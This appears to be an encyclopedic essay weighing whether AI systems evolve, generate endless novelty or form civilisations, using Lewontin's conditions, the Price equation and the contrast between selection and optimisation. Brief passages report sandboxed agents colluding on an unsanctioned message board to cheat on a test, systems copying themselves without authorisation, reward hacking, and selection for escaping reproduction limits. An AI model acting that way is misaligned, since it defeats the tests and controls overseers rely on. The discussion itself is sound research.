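# Do AI systems already evolve or form civilisations? The evidence for and against

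## Three claims and the systems they are about

Since the early 2020s, some researchers and commentators have claimed that AI systems evolve by natural selection, some that they can keep producing novelty indefinitely, and some that large groups of them behave like societies or civilisations. Nearly all these systems run on language models, and much of the disagreement depends on how people train those models and what software they build around them.

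### Language models and agents

A language model is a program that takes text and computes the probability of each token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. To produce text, the software picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that determine how input turns into output.

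The weights start as random values, and training changes them. In pretraining, the first stage, developers run the model over a vast body of text and measure its loss. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, the loss for that token is −log *p*, so a confident wrong guess produces a high loss. An algorithm called gradient descent calculates which way to move each weight to lower the loss, moves them all a small step, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Drexler (2026), in *The Resource Frame*, contrasts this with the fate of organisms. An organism that fails to reproduce contributes nothing further, whereas even a poor intermediate state of a model carries information forward, because the next adjustment starts from it.

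Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model generates its own answers, and a person, a program or another model scores them. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For example, a program might give a point to code that passes its tests. The score comes from outside the model, as Drexler notes, and somebody had to write it or set up the process that produces it. The weights normally stay fixed after release. Conversations do not change them, and everyone using the same version of a model is using the same weights.

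An agent is a program that calls a language model in a loop and carries out the actions the model chooses. The program sends the model a goal, a list of tools and a record of what has happened. The model outputs text that names an action, such as a web search or a command to run. The program performs the action, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. In *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, the computer scientist Newport (2026) describes how a primary loop can break a job into smaller steps and send each to a secondary loop with its own prompt, which may start further loops. People usually call the result an "agent swarm", though Newport would rather call it a prompt management strategy.

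Two agents can differ in their weights, because they call different models or differently trained versions of one model. Their tools can differ, so that one has a web browser and an email account while the other can only submit a number. They may hold different notes, meaning files, memories or messages from earlier work. They can also have different system prompts, the standing text instructions that a model receives before its task. Even a system prompt of a line or two can matter a great deal. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had populations of twenty agents multiply and subtract five-digit numbers. The agents all used the same model and tool and had no memory, so only their system prompts differed. Whenever an agent went bankrupt, a reworded copy of a profitable agent's prompt took its place. After 25 rounds, the agents answered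 94% of problems correctly under one payment rule and 10% under another.

### Three claims that come apart

The claim about natural selection is that variants differ in ways their copies inherit, and that some leave more copies than others because of those differences, with nobody choosing among them towards a goal. The claim about endless novelty is that a process is open-ended, meaning it keeps producing new kinds of things without levelling off. The claim that a group of agents is a society or civilisation is about relations within the group, such as whether its members adapt to one another or keep to shared conventions.

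Any one of these claims can be true when the other two are false. Pilgrim and colleagues' agents never exchange messages, so they have no social life, and under the second payment rule they settle on short, mostly wrong answers rather than continuing to invent. Yet some prompts die out and others spread because of what they make the model do. Sakana AI's *Digital Red Queen* is another example. In it, a language model writes small battle programs that must beat a growing set of past opponents, and the programs' behaviour converges even though their code differs.

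Novelty does not require a population. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes a single agent that sets its own next task instead of waiting for a user to supply one. If such an agent kept producing kinds of work that nobody had seen before, year after year, it would be open-ended even without rivals, descendants or neighbours. This long-running agent is hypothetical, but its possibility is enough to show that the ideas are distinct.

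Group behaviour can also appear without selection. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,000 agents each chose between two meaningless options, with no right answer and no reward for agreeing. The agents began to agree anyway. A shared convention like this can arise without any agent reproducing, but it is only a small piece of social behaviour, far short of a civilisation.

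### Who makes the claims and who disputes them

In *Darwin's LLMs*, Turtel makes the boldest claim, that natural selection is already shaping released models. Models vary, modified copies keep most of their parents' traits, and developers download some models millions of times and others never. Most scientists on this side of the argument make predictions instead. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning about "evolvable AI" in April 2026. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they expect that systems meeting all the criteria for Darwinian evolution will soon exist. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) turned this into the statement that "we are entering the era", but the three scientists have been more careful. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they point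 out that current systems have copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in other computers, but add that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution". *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) likewise predicts that a form of evolution will emerge as AI systems design their successors, with humans deciding, at least at first, which lineages receive computing power.

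The main sceptics are the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich. Their paper *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) responds to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who had argued that natural selection would give AI systems drives for self-preservation and dominance. They grant that AI development may satisfy a minimal definition of natural selection, but they liken it to domestication, in which people with foresight choose what to breed and can select for docility. Boudry's later essay *What Does AI Want?* adds that a deployed model's future propagation does not depend on how well it deceives anyone. That seems right for a single running copy but is less obvious for a family of models, since what users like about one version can affect which versions its developer keeps and builds on. Both sides agree that AI systems reproducing without human supervision would be dangerous, so much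 of their disagreement is about who controls the copying now and how long that control will last.

*TerraLingua* (2026) defends the claim of endless novelty. It studies language-model agents that share a world and have no objectives set in advance, and it presents what they do as open-ended behavioural development. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* is more doubtful, holding that open-endedness requires qualities that current agents have not shown. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) offers some direct evidence for this doubt. It used AI agents in place of the human users of Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by picking the ones they wanted to vary further. In runs where the agents could publish as often as they liked, they tended to publish one minor variation after another on an image they had already settled on, even after warnings against it. Those runs were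 preliminary, and the study suggests that its later limits on the agents may themselves hold novelty back.

Talk of civilisations spread in August 2026, after an incident at OpenAI in which agents in separate sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on a test. Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 of them. In *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) told the story as history, comparing the succession of lead agents to Alexander the Great succeeding Philip. The agents themselves called their group a "collective". Newport objected to "civilizations", arguing that a swarm is a set of managed prompts, but cautioned on 1 September that this account fits ordinary coding tools and could give the wrong idea of how OpenAI had launched its agents. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*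 (2026) raises a different objection, based on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The study looked for lasting changes in agents' behaviour caused by their interactions, and found a great deal of activity but no robust socialisation.

### Why the answer matters

Selection can produce traits that nobody specified. In the market where accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, Pilgrim and colleagues charged agents for each token of output and neither rewarded correct answers nor penalised wrong ones. Models that write out their working get more sums right but use more tokens, so selection for brevity also made the population worse at arithmetic. The agents never learned the payment rule and received no feedback, so they could not have been acting strategically, and questioning each one about its intentions would not have revealed a problem.

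Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that any imperfect limit on the reproduction of AI systems will select for traits that help systems escape it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. They therefore want human control over reproduction to be centralised and complete, a remedy that would make little sense if nothing were evolving.

Optimisation on a fixed objective goes wrong in other ways, mostly because the objective is poorly chosen. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models an agent that generates variants of itself, evaluates them and keeps the best. If the evaluation measures something other than what the developers intended, more search only brings the agent to the wrong behaviour faster, while its measured performance keeps improving. Drexler's example is social media, where algorithms have caused harm by maximising engagement, as they were designed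 to do. The natural remedies are a better measure and an independent check on the results.

The two kinds of failure can be hard to tell apart. A payment rule that ignores wrong answers is itself a poor objective, and a sceptic could explain the collapse in accuracy as the result of a badly designed incentive, without invoking evolution. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that their result looks somewhat like reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing the task the reward was meant to encourage, but reply that they gave the agents no reward function to exploit. The distinction matters to regulators. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) argues that before anyone can restrict replication or heredity, regulators need a reproducible way to determine when a deployment has become evolvable enough to justify the restriction.

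### The candidate populations

The question of whether "AI" evolves is too vague to test unless it specifies a population and what passes from one member to the next. Five candidates come up repeatedly, of which programs are the most familiar to engineers. Lo and Zhao explain that systems such as FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine propose changes to programs or agents, evaluate the results and build on the successful ones.

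| Population | What copying passes on | What decides which variants spread |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts | The text of the instructions, often reworded on the way, while the model underneath stays the same | In the market of Pilgrim and colleagues, an agent's profits |
| Programs, including the code of agents | Source code with edits | A score on a test |
| Released models | Weights, either unchanged or after further training | Developers and users, who download, adapt or abandon models |
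| Messages, posts and notes | Text that another agent reads into its own prompt | Whether agents find the text, use it and repeat it |
| Agents in a simulated town | News and habits; in many towns no agent has offspring | Which agents meet, and what they take up from each other |

Released models are the hardest of these to define. Turtel holds that the thing that replicates is a trait or a pattern of weights, and that the model is only its vehicle. Such a trait can spread without anyone copying a file. Turtel cites work by Anthropic researchers in which one model passed its preference for owls to another through training data made up only of numbers. Drexler observes that when one team publishes a useful design, its rivals can adopt it at once, whereas bats will never acquire birds' wings. A family tree of models therefore has many cross-links, and resemblance between two models is weak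 evidence that one descends from the other.

An agent that learns a trick from a message board keeps the same weights. This is cultural transmission, and if anything evolves, it is the text. Agents in a simulated town without births cannot evolve by natural selection, because none of them leaves descendants. They may still form habits or invent things, so they are relevant to the claims about society and novelty.

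## What makes a process evolution by natural selection

### Lewontin's conditions

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions. Members of a population differ (variation). Members with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates (differential reproduction). Offspring resemble their parents (heredity). Lewontin held that a population that meets all three conditions will evolve.

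Lewontin first defined heredity as a correlation between the reproductive success of parents and that of their offspring. The philosopher Godfrey-Smith pointed out in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007) that this is stricter than necessary. Suppose tall individuals have more children than short ones, the children inherit their parents' height, and height then stops affecting how many children individuals have. The population has become taller, even though the parents' reproductive success did not pass to their children. Lewontin later required only that individuals resemble their relatives, and their parents in particular, more than they resemble unrelated individuals.

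Evolution by natural selection doesn't require genes. Lewontin wrote that a population would evolve just as well if the resemblance came from culture. The conditions don't require a struggle either. When two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the strain that divides faster still becomes a larger share of the total. Even molecules outside a cell can meet the conditions. The biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed RNA with its chemical building blocks and an enzyme that copies it, and copying errors produced mutants. With a chemical that slows copying, one mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. So a population of prompts or programs isn't disqualified just because its members are not alive.

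Two of Godfrey-Smith's problem cases are relevant to counting copies of software. In one, a disease kills some individuals and spares others, but none reproduce. The population's makeup changes, but he regards this as only a fragment of natural selection because there is no next generation. A developer who deletes the worst half of a set of agents and makes no new ones has done the same thing. In the other case, every individual leaves exactly two offspring, but one type reproduces sooner and takes over. Both types have the same number of offspring per individual, so fitness has to take account of time.

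Lewontin's conditions also don't distinguish natural selection from artificial selection. A breeder's pigeons meet them, and so does a population of programs from which an engineer picks the ones to copy. The distinction matters a great deal in arguments about AI, although Godfrey-Smith says it matters little in biology itself.

### What counts as a copy

Measuring heredity or fitness requires knowing which individual is the parent of which, as Godfrey-Smith stresses in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009). This is usually easy with deer but often not with software, and biologists' own arguments about the "unit of selection" show how much confusion can follow.

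The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) sets out two terms introduced by the biologist Richard Dawkins. A replicator is anything that is copied. A vehicle houses replicators and helps to preserve and spread them. A deer is a vehicle, and its genes are the replicators. Instead of "vehicle", the philosopher David Hull preferred "interactor", meaning something that interacts with its environment as a single unit and so affects which replicators spread. In Pilgrim and colleagues' arithmetic market, the text of a prompt is the replicator, and the agent that runs on it and makes or loses money is the interactor.

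Godfrey-Smith, in *Philosophy of Biology*, rejects this division of labour. Lewontin's conditions involve only one kind of thing, which varies, reproduces and passes on traits. Faithful copying is one way to achieve heredity, but humans evolve even though a child is not a copy of either parent. That seems right about what evolution requires, but the older vocabulary is still useful for agents, because the text that spreads and the program that acts on it are clearly different objects.

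Suppose an agent writes a tip in a shared file, and fifty other agents copy it into their own notes. The tip now has fifty copies, though no agent has reproduced. Someone who says "the agents are evolving" could be mistaking the evolution of tips for the evolution of agents.

In *Price's equation made clear*, the biologist Gardner (2020) lists four things that any claim about selection involves: the unit (here, a tip), the arena or population in which units succeed or fail (all the tips in these agents' notes), the character under selection (say, a tip's length) and the target, or measure of success (how many times agents write the tip down). If an advocate and a sceptic don't agree on these, they can count different things without noticing.

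Naming the unit also prevents one kind of evidence from being mistaken for another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the question of what gets replicated from the questions of who benefits and where adaptations appear. For example, a tip might spread because it is catchy, without helping the agents that repeat it.

### The Price equation

Once the unit is clear, the next step is to work out how much of a change is due to selection, usually with an equation that George Price published in *Selection and Covariance* in 1970. Price applied it to genes but noted that it also works elsewhere. For example, if students' chances of passing a course depend on their IQ, the equation gives the difference in average IQ between those who start the course and those who finish.

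The equation describes the change in a trait's average value from parents to their descendants. For each parent, let *z* be its trait value and *w* the number of copies it leaves. Let Δ*z* be the average trait value of those copies minus the parent's. E( ) means the average over all parents, and a bar also means an average, so *w̄* is the average number of copies per parent.

A parent contributes *w* copies with an average trait of *z* + Δ*z*. The average trait among all the copies is therefore E(*w*(*z* + Δ*z*))/*w̄*. Subtracting the parents' average, *z̄*, gives the total change:

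Δ*z̄* = E(*wz*)/*w̄* − *z̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*

The covariance of *w* and *z* measures whether parents with more of the trait leave more copies. By definition, Cov(*w*, *z*) = E(*wz*) − *w̄z̄*. Dividing by *w̄* turns this into E(*wz*)/*w̄* − *z̄*, which is the first part of the expression above. Substituting it gives the Price equation:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*

The covariance part is the selection term. The rest is the transmission term, which covers every way in which copies differ on average from their parents. It weights each parent by the number of copies it leaves.

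Take four prompts of different lengths, and suppose that whatever rewrites them always adds 20 tokens.

| Length of prompt (*z*) | Copies left (*w*) | Length of each copy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 120 |
| 200 | 1 | 220 |
| 300 | 1 | 320 |
| 400 | 0 | – |

The average length starts at 250 tokens, and the average number of copies is 1. Multiplying each length by its number of copies gives 200, 200, 300 and 0, which average 175. The selection term is therefore 175 − 250 = −75. The transmission term is (2 × 20 + 20 + 20 + 0)/4 = +20. The two terms add up to −55, so the average should fall to 195. The four copies are 120, 120, 220 and 320 tokens long, an average of 195.

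Shorter prompts leave more copies, but rewriting makes every prompt longer, so the fall in average length from 250 to 195 tokens understates the effect of selection. If rewriting added 75 tokens instead of 20, the average would stay at 250 and there would seem to be no selection. Godfrey-Smith uses cases like this to show that a population can meet Lewontin's conditions of variation, heredity and differential reproduction without changing, because a bias in inheritance can cancel their effect.

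It is easier to make the opposite mistake and see selection where there is none. Suppose each of the four prompts leaves one copy, and rewriting removes 55 tokens from each. The average length again falls from 250 to 195 tokens, but the selection term is now zero and mutation bias accounts for the whole change.

In *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, Nettle (2020) ran three simulations in which songs grew simpler, but selection explains the trend in only one. Each simulation had 1,000 singers per generation for 20 generations, and every new singer learned from five members of the previous generation. In one, singers with simpler songs attracted more pupils, who reproduced what they heard without bias. In another, pupils chose their teachers at random but tended to forget the surprising parts of songs. In the third, selection favoured complexity because pupils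 preferred teachers with complicated songs, but the pupils forgot so much that their own songs came out simpler. The graphs of all three look almost identical, so the trend alone doesn't show whether selection caused it.

Nettle explains that biologists can often ignore the transmission term because cells copy DNA very faithfully and mutations are not biased towards what would be useful. People, however, forget, tidy up and improve what they pass on. A language model that rewords a prompt can also introduce a bias, perhaps towards politeness or length. If every prompt in a population becomes more polite over twenty rounds of rewording, this bias alone may explain the change.

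Some mathematicians and biologists think the Price equation is empty. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012) quotes critics who compare it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice to score one more goal than your opponent. The critics are right that the equation is true by definition and predicts nothing. To use it, one must already know who descended from whom, and the numbers may be different in the next generation. Frank and Gardner answer that the equation is useful because it separates selection from everything else that causes change. That doesn't help much in forecasting how AI systems will change, but it is what one needs to decide what caused a change already recorded. Computers can also keep better records of the descent involved than any field biologist.

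### Drift and the neutral control

A selection term of −75 can arise by chance, even if being short didn't help. Suppose a lottery decides which of the four prompts to copy, with four draws and an equal chance for every prompt in each draw. Of the 256 equally likely sequences of draws, 35 give a selection term of −75 or lower, which is about one in seven. Biologists call changes produced by chance "drift".

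Drift matters less in large populations. With 1,000 prompts of each length and 4,000 draws, luck would typically shift the average length by only a token or two. But experiments with agents often use small populations because running language models costs money. If a small population is copied at random for long enough, all the survivors descend from a single founder, so one lineage taking over is weak evidence that it was better.

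This is why an experiment needs a neutral control. The experimenter repeats the run with the same starting prompts, the same model doing the rewriting and the same number of copies per round, but chooses at random which prompts to copy. Any mutation bias and drift remain, but traits no longer affect survival. In the example with four prompts, neutral runs would average 270 tokens after one round, because rewriting still adds 20, but individual runs would vary a lot. Many neutral runs show the range that bias and drift can produce, and selection becomes a good explanation when the real run falls well outside that range. Nettle's simulation with randomly chosen teachers is in effect a control of this kind.

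A neutral control measures how rewriting changes prompts in general, but successful prompts might change differently. For example, the model might lengthen plain, popular prompts and leave elaborate ones alone. Part of the transmission term then depends on both copying success and rewriting, and theorists disagree about whether to count that part as selection. The philosopher Samir Okasha does, while Godfrey-Smith sees no principled reason to assign it to either selection or transmission. In an experiment, it would be sensible to report it separately.

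Even a clear difference from the neutral runs doesn't show which trait caused it. Suppose the short prompts all happen to contain the instruction "answer immediately", and only that instruction saves money. Length will then be correlated with success without contributing to it, which biologists call hitchhiking.

Godfrey-Smith therefore adds that a trait evolves by natural selection only if differences in that trait help cause the differences in reproduction. Okasha had instead proposed a statistical test that compares an individual's actual number of offspring with the expected number. Godfrey-Smith replies that an individual can have the expected number by accident. With agents, an experimenter can often check the cause directly by adding padding to the short prompts, deleting the instruction from some of them, and running the same round again, which is rarely possible with evolution in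 the wild.

### More and less Darwinian populations

Lewontin's test is pass or fail, but populations that pass it can differ greatly. In his 2009 book, Godfrey-Smith places them along several dimensions. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* quotes his description of a Darwinian population as a collection of things with "the capacity to undergo evolution by natural selection". Paradigm cases score highly on most of the dimensions, while marginal cases do little more than meet the basic conditions.

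The philosopher Daniel Dennett goes through the dimensions in a review symposium, Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues' *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2011):

- **Fidelity of heredity.** If copying is too sloppy, improvements disappear faster than they can accumulate.
- **Abundance of variation.** A population with few differences gives selection little to work on.
- **Competition over reproduction.** This is high when one member's success comes at another's expense. Lewontin's bacteria in unlimited broth have none, so they evolve without being a paradigm case.
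- **Continuity of the fitness landscape.** In a smooth landscape, small changes to a variant make small differences to its fitness, and a population can improve step by step. In a jagged one it gets stuck.
- **Dependence on intrinsic traits.** This is high when members succeed because of what they are like, and low when it is a matter of luck or location.

A population can also move away from the paradigm. The cells of a human body descend from single-celled ancestors that competed with one another. Today a cell's chance of having descendants in the next human generation depends mainly on whether it is in the tissue that makes eggs and sperm, rather than on how healthy it is. Godfrey-Smith calls this shift "de-Darwinizing", and cancer partly reverses it.

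Boudry and Friederich use the framework to argue that AI development is a marginal case. They point to developers' foresight, which they liken to a breeder's, and to the borrowing of ideas across model lineages. In a paradigm case, traits come only from parents, whereas borrowing makes it harder to tell whose success a trait reflects. They acknowledge that bacteria also exchange genes across lineages, so borrowing makes a population less typical but does not disqualify it.

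Dennett thinks the framework neglects a difference that matters for software, between parents that pass on physical material and parents that pass on only a pattern. He imagines a couple who have their genomes sequenced. A computer combines the two genomes, and a laboratory builds the resulting DNA for a baby called Hal. Godfrey-Smith agrees that Hal is the couple's child but denies that this makes inheritance in general a matter of information. By the same reasoning, a program reconstructed on another continent from a transmitted file can be the offspring of the original.

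Some familiar cases show how the conditions and the dimensions work together.

A salt crystal in brine grows and breaks, and its fragments grow in turn. This resembles reproduction, but every fragment has the same structure as any other salt crystal, so there are no distinct lineages for selection to act on. Crystals would evolve by natural selection if they had different flaws, passed those flaws on to their fragments, and grew or broke at different rates because of them. Lewontin describes a similar process in the biochemist Alexander Oparin's theory of the origin of life, in which the chemical composition of droplets determined how fast they grew and broke up, so that some compositions would replace others.

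Files on a disk are copied almost perfectly, so copying creates almost no new variation. A backup program copies every file once, so the files don't differ in fitness. If people copy some files more than others, the popular ones become more common, but no new variants appear, and selection can only sort those that already exist. Boudry and Friederich put most computer viruses in this class because they multiply without mutating. If a language model edits each file as it copies it, new variants appear again, and mutation bias becomes possible.

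Firms differ, and some fail while others prosper, but a successful firm usually grows instead of having offspring. Bankruptcies alone aren't enough for natural selection, which also requires reproduction. Firms also copy one another's ideas. A franchise chain is a better candidate, because each new branch starts with its parent's manual, and a change that one branch makes could pass to the branches it founds. It is often easier to treat the business practice as the unit that evolves and the firm as its carrier.

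A rumour changes with nearly every telling, and some versions spread further than others. A version may spread because of what it says, or only because a popular person repeated it. The bigger problem is whether rumours are copied accurately enough. There is no heredity if listeners change the story so much that the tenth version resembles the first no more than it resembles any other rumour. The main dispute about cultural evolution is whether people copy what they hear or remake it.

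### Are ideas copied or rebuilt?

People learn from friends, teachers and strangers as well as from their parents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* explains that a cultural trait can therefore spread even though it reduces the fitness of those who have it. The same could happen among AI agents. A message that persuades each agent to spend its budget passing the message on might spread widely even as those agents run out of budget.

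Dawkins called units of culture "memes" and said they copy themselves from mind to mind as genes do from body to body. The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber has long objected that minds do not work like photocopiers. In *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (2014), Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber give the example of a lecturer who misspells a word on the board. A student taking notes will probably write the word correctly, because she already knows the spelling. If she were simply copying, the error would pass into her notes and on to anyone who copied them. Contagious laughter is a more extreme case, because one person's laugh sets off another's, but the second person already knew how to laugh.

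If transmission is copying, traditions stay the same because the copies are accurate. Claidière and colleagues argue that they can also stay the same because learners form similar ideas from different inputs. For example, children hear people call many different shades "red", yet they settle on much the same idea of a typical red, because human colour vision makes some shades stand out. Sperber and colleagues call such points of convergence attractors. They accept that selection happens in culture, but treat it as a special case of a broader process in which ideas move towards attractors.

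Defenders of cultural evolution have several answers. The anthropologist Gil-White (2008) says that demanding memes exactly like genes would "sell Darwinism short". Godfrey-Smith's argument against replicators also supports the defenders' case, since heredity requires only that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble others, and a retold story can do that without being a copy. The biologist Peter Richerson and the anthropologist Robert Boyd have pointed out that when people learn from several others and average what they see, errors may cancel out, which can keep a tradition stable even when each act of learning is inaccurate.

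These answers refute the claim that culture cannot evolve by selection because it lacks replicators, but they are much weaker against Sperber's point about causes. If learners bring every version of a story back to the same form, any advantage one version had is lost at the next telling, and the story's final shape reflects the learners. In the Price equation, the transmission term accounts for this change. Its size varies from case to case. For example, a child learning to tie a shoelace tries to copy exactly, whereas an experienced cook changes a new recipe from the start.

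AI agents can forward a file unchanged, which is replication in the strictest sense, or summarise it in their own words. Agents that run on the same model also share habits of phrasing, so if two of them use the same odd expression, one may have learned it from the other, or the model may simply tend to produce it. An experimenter can test this by planting something the model would be unlikely to write unprompted, such as a consistent misspelling or an invented name. If it survives many retellings, the text has heredity. If the agents correct it at the first opportunity, they are reconstructing the text from what they already know instead of copying it.

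## How selection among variants differs from optimisation on a fixed objective

A neutral control can show that some variants spread because of their traits, but not that natural selection is responsible, because a program that copies whichever prompt scores highest on a test would produce the same result. Comparing the equations for selection with those for optimisation and learning is only of limited help, because in their simplest forms they are often the same.

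### One equation in several fields

The simplest model of selection is the replicator equation. Suppose a variant makes up a share *x* of a population and leaves *w* copies per member, while the population as a whole averages *w̄* copies. The variant's share in the next generation is

*x*′ = *xw*/*w̄*

If half the prompts in a population leave two copies each and the other half leave three, the average is 2.5 copies per prompt. The first group's share of the population falls to 0.5 × 2/2.5 = 40%, and the second group's rises to 0.5 × 3/2.5 = 60%.

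Suppose a statistician has a coin that is equally likely to be fair or biased, and that a biased coin would land heads three times in four. She tosses it once and gets heads. Using Bayes' rule, she multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by its likelihood, which is the probability of heads under that hypothesis, and divides by the average likelihood. The probability that the coin is fair becomes 0.5 × 0.5/0.625 = 40%, and the probability that it is biased becomes 0.5 × 0.75/0.625 = 60%. The arithmetic is the same as for the prompts, although nothing has reproduced.

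Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, and Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, independently noticed the similarity between Bayesian updating and the replicator equation. Population shares correspond to the probabilities of hypotheses, and fitness corresponds to likelihood. Bayesian updating is a special case of the replicator equation because the likelihood of a hypothesis does not depend on its rivals, whereas a variant's fitness may depend on which other variants are present. Shalizi describes Bayesian updating as selection without variation.

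Computer scientists use much the same rule, called "multiplicative weights", in algorithms that must choose repeatedly among several options. The algorithm gives each option a weight, multiplies the weight by 1 + ε × payoff after every round, and rescales the weights to add up to one. Chastain, Livnat and colleagues (2012), in *Multiplicative Updates in Coordination Games and the Theory of Evolution*, proved that in a model without mutation, gene variants in a sexually reproducing species follow exactly this rule when differences in fitness are very small, with ε equal to the strength of selection. Meir and Parkes (2015), in *On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm*, extended the result to larger differences in fitness, but concluded that the result implies nothing about the population beyond what already follows from the fact that the population settles down.

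The replicator equation also describes simple agents that learn by trial and error. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) credits this finding to Börgers and Sarin and to Sato and Crutchfield. The "shares" are then a single agent's probabilities of choosing each action.

### When mutation computes a gradient

Some training methods borrow their whole vocabulary from biology. In evolution strategies, a program "mutates" a network's weights, measures the "fitness" of the results and produces a new "generation". Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used a version that starts from one network with weights θ. The program makes *n* copies, adds random noise σε to the weights of each, and lets each copy attempt the task to obtain a score *F*. It then updates the original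 network once, with a step size α:

θ ← θ + α × (1/*n*σ) × Σ*F*ε

If a network has a single weight θ, currently 3, and its score is −θ², the slope of the score at that point is −6. With σ = 0.1, the program tries two copies with opposite noise, ε = +1 and ε = −1. Their weights are 3.1 and 2.9, and their scores are −9.61 and −8.41. The sum Σ*F*ε is −9.61 + 8.41 = −1.2, and dividing by *n*σ = 0.2 gives −6. The two "mutants" are thus used to estimate the slope, and the update lowers the weight towards 0, where the score is highest. With millions of weights and random noise, the estimate is rougher, but the principle is the same.

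The program then discards the copies, which have all contributed to one successor and leave no separate lines of descendants. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (*Evolution Strategies at Scale*, 2025) applied the method to language models with billions of weights, using only 30 copies at a time. On an arithmetic puzzle, it raised one small model's accuracy from 10.0% to 60.5%, while the best of the reinforcement learning methods they tried reached 32.5%. The method is a powerful way to train a model, but the 30 copies are more like measurements used to update that model than like a population.

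The noisy copies do have some effect on the result. The method maximises their average score, so it favours networks that still work when their weights are disturbed. Lehman and colleagues, in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (2017), found that simulated humanoids trained this way tolerated such disturbances much better than ones trained by reinforcement learning.

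An even simpler procedure changes all of a network's weights at random by a small amount, keeps the change if the loss does not rise, and otherwise reverses it. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved that as the changes become very small, this procedure also becomes a form of gradient descent with added random noise. They note that "a population of individuals is not required". Their proof doesn't cover methods in which many networks exchange information or in which mutations alter a network's structure, and they say that those methods do not reduce to simple gradient descent.

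Random mutation followed by selection can thus amount to gradient descent, and a statistician can revise her beliefs according to the standard equation for natural selection, so finding either kind of mathematics in an AI system is not enough to show whether the system evolves.

### Five questions and how to test them

Researchers who want to distinguish selection from optimisation on a fixed objective look at how a system works. They rely on five differences, each of which suggests a question that an experimenter could answer.

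**Do several variants exist at once, and do some leave more copies than others?** To find out, one can draw the family tree from the system's logs. Under selection the tree branches, and some branches spread while others die out. The tree for an evolution strategy has a single line of descent, with thousands of variants branching off it that leave no descendants of their own. Only this one of the five questions comes directly from Lewontin's conditions. The others help to distinguish natural selection from artificial selection and from engineering.

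**Optimisation on a fixed objective uses a score that somebody wrote down in advance, whereas success in natural selection consists in surviving among the other variants.** A safe way to tell them apart is to ask what would happen if someone deleted the score. If copying stops or becomes random, the score was deciding which variants got copied. Natural selection has no score to delete. Another test is whether a variant's success changes when it moves into a different population, but this can mislead. It works for a program that passes 70% of a set of coding tests, which will pass 70% whatever its rivals do, and for a bargaining strategy, which may do well among generous partners and badly among hard ones. It fails for Lewontin's bacteria in unlimited broth, which evolve even though they grow at the same rate whoever their neighbours are. It also fails for a chess program, whose results depend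 on its opponents even though its developers specified that it should win.

**Is variation blind or directed?** Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, treats each mutation as a small natural experiment, with the parent as the control and the mutant offspring as the treated case. Variation is blind if a mutation's chance of occurring doesn't depend on whether it would help, which is roughly true of single-letter changes in DNA. Gradient descent is at the opposite extreme, since it calculates which change will help before making it. A language model that rewrites prompts is somewhere in between. To find out where, an experimenter could give it false scores for those prompts. If its rewrites change, it was using the scores to direct them.

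Iacovacci also shows how to measure what directed variation contributes. He puts fitness itself into the Price equation as the trait:

Δ*w̄* = Var(*w*)/*w̄* + E(*w*τ)/*w̄*

Here Var(*w*) is the variance in fitness among the parents, and τ is the average amount by which mutation changes the fitness of a parent's offspring. The equation holds if the environment stays constant. The variance term is the effect of selection, and the other term is the effect of mutation. When gradient descent trains a single network, there is no variance, so the selection term is zero and all the improvement comes from the changes gradient descent makes. In a population of prompts that a language model rewrites, both terms could be large. If each rewritten prompt is much better than its parent before selection, most of the improvement comes from the language model's rewriting.

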